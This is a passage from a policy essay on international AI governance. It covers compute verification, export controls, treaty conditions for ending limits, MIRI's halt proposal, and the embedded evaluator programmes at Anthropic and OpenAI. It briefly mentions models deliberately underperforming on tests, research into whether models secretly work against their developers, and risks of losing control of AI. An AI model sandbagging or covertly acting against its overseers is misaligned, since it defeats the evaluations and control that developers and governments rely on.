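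Such equipment could reveal less than direct access to model weights, which Chatham House says China cannot accept. But engineers still have to build it and show that it works against a government determined to cheat.

The undeclared 1% also matters more than its size suggests. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.5 a year, a secret project with a hundredth of an open project's resources could match the open project's present capability in about 3.7 years. If they cut it tenfold a year, the secret project would need two years. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible under Plan A, because the open projects would keep advancing. Under a complete halt they would stop, and the secret project could eventually pass them, so a halt needs stricter verification than a slowdown.

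The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt, and Plan A also call for opposite rules on publication. MIRI would restrict publication of methods that let developers reach superintelligence with much less computing power. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research also proposes steering key researchers towards safer work. Under Plan A, research methods would instead be published so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices. Publication helps honest parties check one another, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips. Which rule is better depends on how many chips inspectors are likely to miss.

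### Keeping a lead and sharing it

Export controls slow a follower by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. American officials who see the lead as their best protection support the controls. Controls make it easier to hold the follower to an agreement but harder to hold the leader to one. In the unequal bargain described earlier, the race is worth 4 to the winner, and cooperation gives the leader 4 and the follower 2. If controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the weight the leader must put on the future to keep the bargain rises from 0.56 to 0.71, while the weight the follower must put on it falls from 0.71 to 0.65.

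Export controls are most useful to a regime if the leader is prepared to lift them in exchange for the follower's restraint. If the follower thinks they are permanent, it gains little by signing and has a strong reason to make its own chips. New chipmakers would also make verification harder, because chips are easiest to track while few companies can make them. MIRI warns that monitoring computing power would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded first. Kokotajlo's list of interim policies includes either enforcing export controls or repealing them, perhaps because leaky controls provoke a rival without holding it back much.

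A leader can instead share benefits, such as by giving the follower cheap access to its models or a portion of the revenue. This keeps the lead intact but makes second place more tolerable. Suppose the follower thinks it has a 40% chance of winning and therefore needs a weight of 0.88 to keep the bargain. If the leader transfers 0.4 to it, so that cooperation is worth 3.6 to the leader and 2.4 to the follower, the required weights become 0.78 and 0.76 respectively. A modest transfer can therefore make up for a disagreement about who is ahead. But the follower has to trust the leader to keep sharing, and access through an interface is easy to withdraw.

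Sharing the technology itself narrows the lead. If both sides then have an even chance of winning, each expects 2 from a race and 3 from cooperation on equal terms, and each needs a weight of only 0.67. But the leader expected 3.2 from the race before it shared, so it would give up its advantage for an agreement worth less to it. It also cannot take the knowledge back if the follower defects.

The table lists what each lever does to the conditions and the main objection to it.

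| Lever | Lead | Time and pace | Capable developers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed slowdown | Shrinks if followers catch up | More time and a gentler rise | More | Someone has to slow down first |
| Export controls | Preserved or widened | May give the leader room to slow down, or make the follower hurry | Fewer abroad, at least for a while | The leader has less need of an agreement |
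| Sharing benefits | Unchanged | Little direct effect | Unchanged | The leader can stop paying |
| Sharing technology | Shrinks | May speed up an unregulated race | More | The leader cannot take it back |
| Verification of computing use | Little direct effect | Makes a slowdown easier to sustain | Unchanged | It may expose secrets and miss hidden chips |

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger, so sharing technology before an agreement is in force could make everyone less careful and shorten the time available. A leader that keeps its lead has room to slow down but less reason to accept common rules. A long slowdown may also let many developers catch up, which would make the rules harder to enforce.

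It would therefore be safer to start limits and inspections before the leader gives up much of its advantage. But a follower will probably object to opening its laboratories first, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. The leader could reduce this problem by relaxing export controls a little after each period of verified restraint, and stopping if the follower cheated. It would then lose only the advantage it had already given up.

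### Deciding when the limits end

States will hesitate to accept limits if they cannot tell how long those limits will last. Lennart Finke examines this problem in his July 2026 paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used for training, while some less capable states stay outside. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so a state complies mainly to protect its reputation. He calls an event that raises the cap a relaxation condition and one that ends the agreement a termination condition.

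None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys defines when the treaty has served its purpose and should end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. He judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
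2. Sovereignty: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke weighs the criteria on the assumption that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If the lead were larger and the leader cared most about reducing the danger, Finke would give more weight to accuracy and less to verifiability and precedent.

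No condition does well on all four criteria. A time limit is easy to verify and common in treaties, but AI may still be unsafe when the limit expires. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. An absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety because the limits may have prevented them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. A single global development project could balance speed and safety more sensibly than competing companies do, but it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation.

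Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

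He bases his figure of four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider acquired enough chips to rival them, the signatories would need to be free of the cap before the outsider could finish building a data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The plan reverses the sequence of the ozone agreements, which began with research. Finke would start with the limit, because AI advances too quickly to wait for research, and leave the conditions for lifting it until later. This partly resolves the circularity, because states could adopt a single numerical cap before they had a full set of standards and use the next five years to write them. On ISO's default schedule, a standard and its first qualified testers would take about four and a half years, which leaves little room for delay.

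Two features weaken the design. First, the agreement ends unless the parties approve new conditions or an extension, so a signatory that wants to race can refuse both and wait for it to lapse. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect this could spend the last months preparing to expand. Second, the cap would loosen as methods improve. If methods became 3.5 to 10 times as efficient each year, the same computing power would do what took 500 to 100,000 times as much five years earlier. Having less computing power for experiments would probably slow research, but the cap would still loosen. Finke accepts that a cap would not stop progress and considers only how to raise it, whereas the organisation might have to lower it to hold the danger steady.

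### Alternatives if the conditions fail

MIRI compares four ways in which states could respond to advanced AI. Each relies on different circumstances.

| Response | How it would work | What it needs | Main danger, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | States build the means to monitor and stop frontier development, then probably impose a long moratorium | Agreement among the main powers and reliable verification | Central control could entrench authoritarian rule, though MIRI thinks this unlikely if states cooperate |
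| US national project | Washington takes more control of development, guards secrets and restricts chips in order to reach superintelligence first | A large lead that officials can measure accurately | Loss of control over AI, war or sabotage |
| Light regulation | Companies make most of the decisions | No agreement | Loss of control and misuse of openly available models |
| Threats of sabotage | States deter dangerous projects by threatening cyberattacks or the destruction of data centres | Good intelligence about rivals' progress | Escalation to war |

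MIRI regards only the halt as acceptable because it believes that current methods will probably lead to AI that nobody can control and to human extinction. On that view, even a decisive lead is worthless, because power would pass from the winning country to its AI systems. Someone who thinks alignment is easier could reasonably prefer light regulation or a national project, as Convergence Analysis suggests when it matches strategies to scenarios. It is easier to accept MIRI's weaker claim that states could build the off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop development, before they agree on whether to use it.

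A halt would also have to meet the requirements of a standards regime. MIRI says it would have to be lasting, global and enforceable, which demands more cooperation than a rule about testing. But "stop" is simpler to specify than "develop safely", so a halt depends less on years of technical drafting. A national project doesn't need a rival's consent, but a government that misjudged its lead might rush unnecessarily or take more time than it had. MIRI notes that models may deliberately underperform on tests, which would make the lead even harder to measure.

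Threats of sabotage could work without mutual trust, and some states might tolerate inspectors to avoid an attack. But threats deter only projects that other states can see. The states making them also have to define which projects are dangerous, and MIRI suggests international agreements could supply that definition. A system of threats may therefore need a common standard too. Even if countries stopped racing for military advantage, they could still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

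A coalition could instead write a standard and bar outsiders that don't follow it from its market. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is based on this idea, and American aviation regulators used a similar method. How well it works depends on the coalition's size. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in each of five countries, and complying would cost it 25% of its revenue. If one country requires the standard, the developer gives up that market, because it loses only 20%. If two require it, refusing would cost 40%, so the developer complies. But if the developer earned 80% of its revenue at home, it would not comply even if every foreign country joined, since refusing would cost it only 20%.

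Openly published models are another difficulty for a coalition, because a government can stop companies from selling or hosting a model more easily than it can stop people from downloading the weights. The coalition would also need the United States, which has the most capable developers and the most influence over chips. Kokotajlo proposes that Washington regulate first, which would in effect create a coalition of one. MIRI likewise thinks an American pause could give Washington leverage for a global one, if it was confident that other countries' systems were not yet a threat.

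### What the accord and the evaluator pledges have produced

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. The White House accord of September commits its six signatories to safety protocols, internal teams, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

By early December, the main result was a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has met its commitments, but CNA does not mention a penalty for missing them or a common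 text for the standards.

The government may add a legal duty to report AI incidents. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around 1 February. The force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter covers security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. A legal duty would supply the domestic reporting that Triolo considers necessary for the incident channel with China. However, Representative Lori Trahan objects that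 the force has no durable strategy backed by Congress.

Anthropic has done the most to carry out its pledge on evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access and reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity group at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

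OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
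- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will review internal alignment evaluations, in a pilot that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says will last six weeks.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

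Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and none can read its internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

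Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less, and did not mention the earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the programme to the accord. The programme is still a real gain in access, and OpenAI expects to deepen it. But the two companies made similar promises within the same month and then interpreted them differently, which a common standard is meant to prevent. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

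Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot end their access by changing its policy. Evaluators who depend on an invitation are less able to insist on seeing something, even if they may publish freely.

Outsiders also may not be able to check embedded evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed. A Chinese regulator would have little reason to accept an American organisation's word about an American company, so an international regime would need evaluators whom both sides trust, or evidence that both can inspect.
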